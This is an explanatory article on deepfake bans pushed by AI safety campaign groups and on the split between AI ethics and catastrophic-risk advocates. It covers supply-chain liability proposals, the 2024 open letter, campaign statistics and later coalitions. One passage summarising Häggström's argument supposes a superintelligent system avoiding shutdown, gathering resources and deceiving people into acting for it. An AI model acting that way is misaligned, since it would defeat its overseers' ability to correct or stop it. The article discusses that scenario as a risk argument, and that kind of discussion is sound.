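# Deepfake campaigns by AI safety advocates and the dispute over present harms and catastrophic risk

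## Deepfakes, catastrophic risk and the groups that campaign on AI

A deepfake is an AI-generated voice, image or video of a person that a reasonable person would take as real, and that is either made without consent or grossly misleading. Between December 2023 and June 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group formed over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, pressed governments to ban deepfakes. Other groups with the same fear have since taken up harms that AI causes today. This is part of an older dispute among AI researchers and campaigners over whether work on present harms helps or hinders efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

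### Deepfakes and their uses

The word "deepfake" first appeared in 2017, for videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors, according to *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The early tools required some technical skill, but newer generative models need little more than a typed prompt. Ofcom noted cases in the UK, the US and Spain of children making fake nude images of one another.

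Definitions of deepfakes vary, which matters to anyone drafting a ban. Miotti and Wasil (2024) set two conditions in *Combatting deepfakes*, a ControlAI policy paper: the person shown has not consented, and a reasonable person would mistake the result for real. A 2024 open letter also included fakes that are "grossly misleading", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy*. Ofcom's definition is wider still, covering any audio-visual content that AI has generated or altered and that misrepresents someone or something, so a fake picture of an empty battlefield counts. Ofcom pointed out that a sexual deepfake of a politician can hurt her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Read strictly, a test that requires the fake to be mistaken for real would exclude that case.

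Sexual imagery is one of the most common uses of deepfakes. Ofcom cited an estimate by the campaign group My Image My Choice that the most popular deepfake sites held over 276,000 such videos, with more than 4.2 billion views in total. The great majority are thought to show women. In a ten-country survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without their consent. That figure includes only people who knew about the images and were willing to say so.

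Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people their victims trust. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to get the firm Arup to authorise $25 million in transfers in January 2024. Voices may be easier to fake than faces. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

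Some political deepfakes are famous, but the evidence that they have an effect is weaker. In a forged recording, the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, appeared to disparage Armistice Day parades, and in a forged video, President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a study in which 27,000 people in 27 countries found AI-generated fake news more believable and said they were more willing to share it, though these survey answers do not show that it changes votes. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), an article on the international report's findings, noted only limited evidence outside experiments that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people or that internet users share such content widely. Convincing fakes also do indirect harm by letting guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake,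 which researchers call the liar's dividend.

The uses run into each other. Sexual deepfakes of women journalists, in Ofcom's example, humiliate the person shown and also discourage critical reporting.

### Present harms, catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Deepfakes are a present harm of AI, meaning a harm that AI systems already cause. Other present harms include biased decisions in hiring or health care and harm to children who use AI products. Much of the literature calls these "near-term" or "immediate" harms. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, with human extinction as the extreme case.

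Most arguments for the extreme case involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (ControlAI uses a stricter definition, under which the system is more intelligent than all of humanity combined.) *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) summarizes the argument. Häggström is a mathematician who says he sympathizes mostly with the safety side. His first premise is that people can, in the not-too-distant future, build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power. His second is that such a machine may end up with goals that leave out human welfare unless its makers take great care. Almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, which would likely bring it into conflict with humans. It would not need robots, because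 it could deceive or persuade people into acting for it. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the second premise. Whether to believe the argument at all is one of the deepest disagreements in the dispute. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom he quotes, has called the risk a "ghost story".

### How two camps formed

AI safety advocates are people who campaign on AI chiefly because of catastrophic risk. AI ethics critics are researchers and groups who put present harms first and distrust the emphasis on extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two traditions to different sources. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines outgrew human control. The effective altruism movement, which treats preventing extinction as a moral priority,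 did much to shape the field. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics and the social study of technology, and took up bias, accountability and the openness of automated decisions. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and history that the system reproduces.

The complaint that one side distracts from the other began well before ChatGPT. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018) named the factions "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied in *Bridging near- and long-term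 concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues have many connections and that treating them as separate is a mistake. The division persisted under different names, and in late 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to the field, told an audience in Texas that the two communities despised each other.

Studies of the research literature find more separation than open conflict between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. However, of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of 3,555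 papers as disengaged and only 32 as openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational. The dispute is more open outside the research literature, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) locates it on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between researchers.

Most research in the field called AI safety isn't about catastrophe either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers and counted 28 on catastrophic risk, or 1.3%. Most of the abstracts describe what a model does, such as producing a harmful output or yielding to an attack, and none names Black communities among the people affected. A safety researcher may therefore have little in common with someone who campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) shows why the definition of the term matters. Work on deepfakes plainly belongs to AI safety if the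 term means preventing any harm from AI. If it means preventing catastrophe from future systems, that work counts only when somebody can show that it also lowers the catastrophic risk.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", seem to sort harms by date. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used them to mix several scales. One is time, which covers both how advanced the AI system is and how far off its effects are. Another is the size of the harm. The last is certainty, since "near-term" issues tend to be well understood and "long-term" ones speculative. Writers switched scales within a single definition, calling an issue near-term if society faces it today but long-term if it depends on much more advanced AI.

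A harm can easily rank high on one scale and low on another. An unfair algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations. A forged video that tipped a national election would be a near-term harm and a large one, but there is little evidence to expect it. Deepfakes rank low on the scale of size if one considers a single victim, but a good deal higher if one counts them all.

People have misunderstood each other because they confused the scales. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and can achieve anything.

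Häggström recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He proposes dropping the term "long-term", since people who expect disaster within the decade do not think of it as a distant concern. Shorter forecasts also matter for campaign strategy, because the less time advocates believe they have, the larger the share of it they lose by spending a year on another subject.

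### 2023

Two public letters brought the fear of extinction from AI to a wider public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks, published a call to pause the training of giant AI systems, which more than 33,000 people signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI. Its more than 500 signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies, as the research centre GovAI noted in its annual report. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders, but it also strengthened some critics' suspicion that the warning served the companies' interests. Complaints that talk of extinction distracted from present harms became more common, and a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI posed risks today.

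Meanwhile, the British government was preparing the first international summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups attended. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists a first roundtable on risks to global safety from the misuse of the most advanced models. Twenty-nine governments, including those of the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration and committed to work together on AI that is safe and "human-centric", according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The declaration expressed shared concern but did not bind its signatories to any particular rule, so campaigners could still try to influence what rules governments adopted.

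### ControlAI's first two campaigns

ControlAI formed in October 2023 with the summit in mind, and Andrea Miotti became its director. Its first campaign, which the group describes in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, targeted responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company keeps building more powerful models and promises to test them and add safeguards as their abilities grow. ControlAI argued that these policies sounded cautious but in practice let companies scale without limit, meaning build ever larger and more autonomous systems. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper also published in October, identified scaling as the main source of extinction risk and treated the summit as a place to begin international coordination.

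The group says that it reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, and that even the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to use the term when asked. It also takes credit for the absence of any endorsement from the summit's communiqué. Many governments helped write that text, however, and the omission does not show whose pressure caused it. The group's press list does document a burst of coverage in the second half of October, much of it based on the claim that AI had a one-in-four chance of destroying humanity.

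ControlAI's second campaign concerned the EU AI Act, then in the last weeks of negotiation. Germany, France and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, from the Act's binding rules and relying on codes of conduct instead. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argued that this would let the most powerful AI escape regulation and make the small businesses that build on these models liable for faults they had not caused. Negotiators agreed in early December on an Act without the exemption, and ControlAI lists the exemption's defeat as an achievement.

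Others opposed the exemption too, including people who disagreed with each other about the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute argued against it in *Protect the EU AI Act*, and so did digital-rights campaigners in Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*. Earlier in the drafting, some of the best-known AI ethics researchers had made a similar demand. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, helped lead a policy brief that urged the EU not to exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI, and 57 people and institutions signed it, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

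Both campaigns dealt with the most powerful models and the companies that build them, as one would expect from a group worried about extinction. The next campaign, from December 2023, dealt with faked voices and faces. An earlier hint of it was a 24 October headline on ControlAI's press list, which reported that voters wanted a ban on deepfakes and also thought AI should not be allowed to become more intelligent than humans. But people can make deepfakes without superintelligence, and banning deepfakes does not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence. Why, then, did the group choose deepfakes, and was the choice sound?

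## The deepfake campaigns of 2023 and 2024

ControlAI publicly argued for a ban because deepfakes were multiplying and no law effectively stopped people from making them. News outlets soon reported examples. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, discouraging them from voting in the primary. The same month, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak circulated online, some of them promoting an investment scam, and sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 47 million views before social networks took them down.

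### Supply-chain liability

ControlAI published its list of demands, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), on 31 January. Miotti and Wasil worked the same ideas into their policy paper early that year. They describe a supply chain that begins with the few groups that have the computers and skill to train a capable image model. Other companies and websites offer the model to users or rent out the machines that run it, and billions of people could then make a deepfake with it. Punishing only the users means finding each of them, usually after the image has spread, but a law that also binds the companies could stop many of the images from being made.

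Sophie Toura, a policy analyst at ControlAI, made the same case to Scottish readers in *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (2024), an article ControlAI paid for. She compared the existing approach to whack-a-mole, in which social networks remove images one at a time and the police look for people who hide behind anonymous accounts.

Supply-chain liability makes everyone who helps make a deepfake possible legally responsible, from the developer of the model to the platform that carries the image, as well as the person who makes it. Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to be liable mostly for negligence. A company would be liable only for deepfakes made with its product that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, but it would have to show that it had taken those steps. They went beyond negligence on one point, proposing that developers be required to guarantee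 that their training data contained no illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

Miotti and Wasil cite precedents for such rules in other industries. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity, and makers of GPS chips must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

Congress already had bills on deepfakes. The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act would have punished people who share intimate deepfakes, and the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would have punished people who make malicious ones without labelling them. Neither covered the companies behind the tools. Miotti and Wasil praised the NO FAKES Act and the NO AI FRAUD Act, which would give people rights over their own voice and likeness, for extending liability to companies.

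### One sexual deepfake, step by step

In October 2023 more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Miotti and Wasil use the case to show what their proposal would change. In a similar case, a boy might use an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image and then post it.

The image begins with a developer that trains a general image model. The proposal would have required this company to limit the model's ability to produce sexual fakes, show that users could not easily get round the safeguards, and vouch for its training data. No US federal law dealt specifically with deepfakes. On 15 February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, proposed that companies could be liable for supplying the means of impersonation fraud, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?* (2024)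 explains. But that rule was only a proposal, and it concerned fraud, which does not include a boy humiliating a classmate. The UK's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, set no rules for model developers either. When researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind many image models, the organisation responsible withdrew it voluntarily.

An app maker then adapts the model to undress people in photographs. Miotti and Wasil class such a company as a model provider. It would have had to take reasonable steps such as keeping the model behind an online interface, requiring verified accounts, monitoring for attempts to make sexual fakes and cutting off the people responsible. OpenAI already offered its image model DALL-E through such an interface. Users of DeepFaceLab, by contrast, download the tool to their own computers, where its makers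 cannot monitor or stop them.

Britain's Criminal Justice Bill, which reached the House of Commons in November 2023, came closest to covering the app maker. It would have made people liable for making equipment with the intent to enable others to create intimate images without consent. Miotti and Wasil warned that an app maker could escape liability by claiming that it meant its product for creating images of people who had consented.

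The app also needs somewhere to store its model and computers to run it. A site that offers deepfake models or code, such as GitHub, would have had the same duties as the app maker. A cloud company would have had to know its customers, look for misuse and cut off offenders. Miotti and Wasil found no law that required cloud companies to look for misuse. Their example is Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which they say lost access to Amazon's computing power after outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in its data. But according to the title of the article they cite, the company that ended its partnership with Civitai was OctoML, which makes the example weaker than they suggest.

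The boy himself would have committed a crime by making the image, even if he had never posted it, and his classmate could have sued him. New Jersey had no law at the time against making or sharing deepfakes, although some other states had laws on sexual ones. A state senator thought the school case was a form of cyber-harassment. It was unclear whether prosecutors would apply the federal law on child sexual abuse material. British law punished some sharing of sexual deepfakes of adults, but not making them. Holyrood's *John Swinney open to working with UK Government on deepfakes legislation* describes the same gap in Scotland, where a 2016 act covers sharing intimate images and threatening to share them.

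Finally, a social media platform carries the image, and British law on platforms was already strict. The Online Safety Act requires them to look for illegal content and limit it, with fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue and possible criminal charges for senior staff. Miotti and Wasil welcomed the act but thought it came into play too late, because users can share a fake hundreds of thousands of times before anyone detects it. They proposed making it a crime to spread a deepfake, but their list of new duties had no separate entry for platforms and did not say in detail what an American platform would have to do. The draft NO FAKES Act was clearer, since it would have made platforms liable for hosting unauthorised replicas.

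### Could a ban reach the tools that people use?

The proposal would be hard to apply to software that people already had. In *Bans on deepfakes take us only so far*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter (Heikkilä, 2024), Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now said that nobody has a button to turn deepfakes off. Many of the harmful ones come from open-source systems, which anyone can download and alter, or from systems built by states, and they spread on encrypted services such as Telegram. Leufer doubted how much a ban could achieve, but he shared ControlAI's view that punishing users was not enough, and he wanted regulation to cover every actor in the chain, including the sites that distribute models.

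Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. Yet when they apply their proposal to the fake Biden call, they assume that malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through interfaces that companies control. That might become true of new models if developers stopped releasing them for download, but people could still use the models already on their computers to make fakes as good as those that did harm in 2023. The proposal would therefore have restricted the open release of image models without removing the copies already downloaded. Miotti and Wasil answer objections about free speech, watermarks and existing law, but they don't discuss what researchers and small firms that rely on open models would lose under this restriction.

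Company-controlled systems can fail too. Heikkilä notes that the Taylor Swift images reportedly came from a Microsoft system, even though large companies try to block such requests. Under a negligence rule, the parties would argue over whether Microsoft's precautions had been reasonable. Such a rule would give companies a reason to improve their filters but would not guarantee that the filters worked.

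Miotti and Wasil relied on older exceptions to the US First Amendment's protection of speech. Copyright law limits what people may publish but allows fair use for purposes such as parody and journalism. Defamation law punishes some false statements, though public officials have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Miotti and Wasil expected a deepfake law to make similar allowances. These precedents show that such a law is possible, but they don't settle how a court would treat a ban that covered political fakes as well as sexual ones.

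Some people preferred to label AI-generated content with watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect. Miotti and Wasil replied that a label does little for a woman in a fake pornographic video. They also cited Harvard research that found a determined attacker can remove any watermark. Leufer worried that if only the large companies mark their output, people might take unmarked fakes, including the most harmful ones, for genuine images.

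### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

In February 2024 the campaign gained many more supporters. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, joined ControlAI and others in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. Heikkilä dates its launch to 23 February, although a press release from 21 February mentioned its website. The Future of Life Institute says on its project page that it launched the campaign, while ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes*, a summary on its website, that it "spearheaded" the coalition.

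Most of the members had little to do with the debate over extinction. They included the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the children's rights organisation Plan International, and women's organisations such as the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and the Women's Media Center. *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from the month of the launch, also lists Women Against Violence Europe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, and the student movement Encode Justice came from AI policy.

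These groups had their own reasons to want a ban. Women's organisations saw deepfakes as a new form of sexual abuse, and performers saw them as a threat to their control over their voices and faces. Supply-chain liability suited both groups. An actor, for example, can often identify the company that sold the tool used to clone her voice, even if she never finds out who used it.

The Future of Life Institute also published a legal analysis on 22 February of whether a planned EU directive on violence against women could make AI developers liable for pornographic deepfakes. *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024), a brief the institute published in May, suggested changes to the bills then before Congress. The institute wanted those bills to address model developers as well as the people who misuse the models.

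The coalition continued after ControlAI's own campaign ended in June. In August, Cumming (2024) announced in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* that the singer Annie Lennox and a musicians' organisation had joined. Lennox, who founded a charity for marginalised women and girls, wanted technology companies to share the blame with the people who make and distribute sexual deepfakes. In October, the Future of Life Institute (2024) was still pressing US lawmakers to make AI developers and deployers liable.

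### The open letter of 21 February 2024

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a separate open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). It has the same title as ControlAI's list of demands from three weeks earlier and introduces its demands in closely similar wording. PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024) credits the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, with helping to prepare or promote the letter. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute promoted it by email. A company funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, owns the website that hosts the letter. Tallinn also signed it, according to Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*.

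Despite the shared title, the signatories did not ask for quite what ControlAI wanted.

| Subject | ControlAI, 31 January | The letter, 21 February |
|---|---|---|
| People who make or spread deepfakes | Criminal penalties for creating or disseminating them | Criminal penalties for knowingly creating harmful ones or knowingly helping them spread |
| Victims | A right to sue for damages | No specific demand |
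| Sexual images of children | No illegal material in training data | A full criminal ban, even where the child is fictional |
| Developers | Reasonable safeguards that users cannot easily get round | A duty to prevent harmful deepfakes, with liability if safeguards are too easy to get round |
| Companies that provide access | Reasonable efforts to prevent, detect and disrupt misuse | The same duty as developers, for software distributors |
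| Proof that an image is real | No specific demand | Wider use of tamper-proof digital seals |

Someone who forwards a fake video believing it is real would commit no crime under the letter's wording, which requires that the person act "knowingly". That person has still helped to disseminate a deepfake, and ControlAI's short text has no exception for this, although a finished law might well have one. But the letter's ban on images of fictional children is broader than ControlAI's demands, because such images may show no real person who could have refused consent. The letter omits cloud companies, to which Miotti and Wasil gave a large role.

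The signatories were more hopeful than Miotti and Wasil about technical ways to establish what is real. A camera can attach a cryptographic seal to an unaltered photograph that an app can later check. This is consistent with the paper's doubts about watermarks, because the seal identifies genuine images instead of fake ones. It would help a voter check a recording of a candidate, but would do little for the girl in New Jersey, whose classmates presumably knew that the pictures were fake.

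Stuart Russell and Oren Etzioni both signed the letter, although in 2016 Russell had disputed Etzioni's dismissal of Bostrom's warnings. Other signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the politician Andrew Yang and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter*, a Reuters report (Tong, 2024), also lists two former presidents of Estonia, researchers at Google DeepMind and one researcher from OpenAI.

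The press release of 21 February claimed more than 300 signatories, and Tong reported over 400 as of that morning. By 23 February the number had passed 850, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). It had reached 1,655 by January 2026. The 2023 pause letter attracted about twenty times as many.

Joy Buolamwini's name came off the list of signatories within hours. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm and bias in AI systems, and her support would have linked the letter to the AI ethics side of the dispute. The press release that PR Newswire first distributed named her as a signatory and quoted her at length on the need to criminalise non-consensual pornography. The first version of the Reuters story, which survives in Global News' *Artificial intelligence experts urge more deepfake ‘safeguards’*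 (2024), also named her. Reuters then updated the story to say that the list no longer included her, and the current version of the press release omits her name and quotes. Neither Reuters nor the release gives a reason.

*AI Deepfakes*, a page of advice and resources from her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, recommends ControlAI's campaign and tells readers they can sign an open letter. It does not mention her removal from Critch's list.

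### The figures behind the campaign

The campaign stated in much of its material that sexual deepfakes had increased by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. Those increases amount to more than five times as many sexual deepfakes and 31 times as much deepfake fraud.

Miotti and Wasil take the first number from *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by the website Home Security Heroes. The organisers described this number inconsistently. In the letter it refers to sexual content from 2022 to 2023, but the press release for the same letter reports a 400% increase in all deepfake creation from 2019 to 2023. The letter gives a 550% rise in the total number of deepfakes for that longer period.

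The letter's two figures are also hard to reconcile if both count everything online. A 550% rise makes the total 6.5 times as large. The letter says that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic, so a 400% (fivefold) increase in the final year would leave growth of only about 30% in the previous three years. The figures are easier to reconcile if the 400% compares the number of new videos made in each year and the 550% compares all existing videos. Either way there was a large increase, but a reader of ControlAI's statement could not tell what had increased fivefold.

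The fraud figure comes from a report by Onfido, which sells identity checks to businesses and so sees people try to pass them with a fake face or document. The figure is useful evidence about that kind of fraud, but it does not measure how often criminals deceive families with cloned voices or how much money victims lose. A new kind of fraud can also grow 31-fold and still be rare, and the campaign's materials give no starting number for either percentage. Both original sources stand to gain from public concern about security.

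The campaign had less trouble showing that people disliked deepfakes. ControlAI reported that 86% of people in the UK supported a ban and 5% opposed one, and Toura reported 89% support among Scottish adults. In the US, the Future of Life Institute cited a Pew Research Center finding that 77% favoured restrictions on making and using deepfakes. The institute called American concern "near-unanimous", which overstates the Pew figure.

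People who want deepfakes banned do not necessarily support supply-chain liability. They may be thinking of the people who make deepfakes and have no opinion about cloud companies. The most relevant figure comes from Cumming, who reported that 75% of Americans favoured holding AI developers liable when people use their image models for harm. Politicians had little to lose by endorsing a popular ban, but none of these polls showed how much the issue mattered to people compared with, say, the cost of living, or whether it would affect anyone's vote.

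### What ControlAI claims to have achieved

ControlAI lists four achievements: the support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that endorsed the group by name, the international coalition, and draft bills for the UK and the US. These are signs of political support or preparation, but none is a change in the law, and they do not show whether the campaign influenced later laws.

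ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* publicly lists 63 legislators as supporters, one fewer than the group claims. They come from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, and from parties that agree on little else. They include the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the Conservative Miriam Cates, and Harriet Harman and Jess Phillips, two of Labour's best-known campaigners on violence against women. The statement they endorsed called for liability for both producing and spreading deepfakes, but did not commit them to voting for any particular text.

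ControlAI offered MPs two ways to turn the statement into law. An MP could attach the group's draft amendment to a bill already in Parliament, which the group considered faster, or introduce its complete draft as a private member's bill. The group invited one willing MP to become the "Parliamentary Deepfakes Champion".

The Scottish motion exists as described, but it was a modest success. Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member who also appears on ControlAI's list, lodged *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024) on 29 February. In it, he expressed support for the group's goals and asked the British government to consider making deepfakes a crime and holding model developers and service providers liable for negligence. In the 129-member parliament, 18 colleagues added their names to the motion. The record does not show that the parliament voted on it.

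### How the organisers linked deepfakes to wider AI risk

ControlAI's material for the public treated deepfakes as a problem in their own right. Its January demands, its campaign statement and Toura's article discuss sexual abuse, fraud and elections, but none of them mentions extinction or superintelligence. The statement even says that most AI-generated media is harmless. A legislator who read only these documents would not have learned about the fear that led to ControlAI's founding, and critics later accused the campaign of misleading people on this point.

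Miotti and Wasil were more open in the conclusion of their policy paper. They call deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid progress in AI has endangered individuals and society, and they expect more such cases as the systems improve. They add that acting on deepfakes would let governments build "guardrails and processes" for later threats, and they refer readers to their earlier papers on extinction risk and on an international limit to the computing power used for advanced AI. They also argue that cloud companies should check their customers, and say that, beyond their use against deepfakes, these checks could help governments notice sudden threats from AI systems.

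Critch's letter opens with the warning of many experts that AI could do "significant harm to humanity" if people handle it irresponsibly, and adds that the ability to imitate real humans makes AI's impact much greater. The letter does not specify the kind of harm, so a signatory could take this to mean extinction or something much less extreme. It also states that signers had different reasons for signing and might not agree with all those it lists. Critch himself explained in the press release that deepfakes were already hurting individuals, communities and democracy.

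The Future of Life Institute went furthest. In April 2024 its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, under the headline "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". It was about how deepfakes could destabilise democracy and national security. On this argument, a forgery could cause a catastrophe without any superintelligence, for instance by deceiving a government during a crisis. That gives people worried about very large disasters a direct reason to work on deepfakes. But the argument applies much better to forged orders and statements by political leaders than to the sexual images that made up most of the problem the campaign described.

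## How other advocacy groups have combined the two since 2024

Advocates have combined work on present harms and catastrophic risk in several ways since the 2024 coalition. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth organisation, work on both. CivAI, a small Californian non-profit, shows lawmakers deepfakes of themselves to help them understand what AI can do. PauseAI UK campaigns on future AI systems but has marched with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms.

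### The Future of Life Institute and Encode

The Future of Life Institute runs separate projects on deepfakes and superintelligence and presents both on its website. Its deepfake page bases the case for a ban mostly on sexual imagery, fraud and elections. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, interviewed Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women about how deepfakes affect women in particular. Further down, the page links to the institute's work on superintelligence, including *Control Inversion*, in which Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. It also links to the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

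A visitor to the site can therefore see both concerns, although people don't have to agree with the institute about superintelligence to support a deepfake ban. The institute may not have given the two projects equal attention. The deepfake page lists no dated work after May 2024, though the institute was still pressing American lawmakers about deepfakes that October.

By April 2026 the institute was promoting a declaration of AI policy priorities with a wider range of supporters than the deepfake campaign. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, named Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among the supporters. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The priorities included keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Both could apply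 to a chatbot that harms a child today and to a future system that escapes control. The Inquirer noted that these allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's worst fears.

The institute also pays people to make videos and other online content about AI safety. It had funded 30 projects since starting the programme in 2025, and told applicants it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Videos backed by AI safety groups do not always mention extinction, and some explain how fast the technology is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. The signatures and number of projects indicate how widely the institute has spread its effort, but not whether people who signed for the sake of accountability later came to support a ban on superintelligence.

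Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began by campaigning on a present harm. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while at high school in California, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised estimates of each defendant's risk. Voters rejected the measure. In 2024 Encode joined the deepfake coalition and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. (California lets outside groups formally sponsor a legislator's bill.) The bill's other sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction.

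Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Encode also co-sponsored. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A legislator could vote for the bill without believing AI might wipe out humanity. Encode can therefore cite a law on advanced models among its results, while ControlAI's deepfake campaign did not produce one.

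### CivAI's demonstrations

Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded CivAI (Civic AI Security Program) after the release of ChatGPT convinced them that AI's effects would arrive within a few years. In their demonstrations, they use publicly available tools and information a person has put online, such as a LinkedIn profile, to build an attack on that person. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reported in May 2025 that the audience sees phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and scandalous news articles about someone they know.

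At an event for legislative staff in Sacramento that month, CivAI copied the voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California State Assembly who had agreed to the use of his likeness. He called the copies "strikingly accurate". Another demonstration produced false news stories and tweets about threats closing polling stations on election day. Such posts could keep people from voting without imitating anyone's face or voice.

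Hansen and Hiregowdara want lawmakers to base their decisions on what AI can do now, and do not ask for any particular policy. Groups that would avoid a campaign for a ban can therefore host the demonstration. CivAI has presented to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of lawmakers from several states, police from the Washington area and AARP, which represents older Americans. The Sacramento event's sponsors, Common Cause California and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, work on elections and democracy. Pluribus News did not quote either founder on human extinction.

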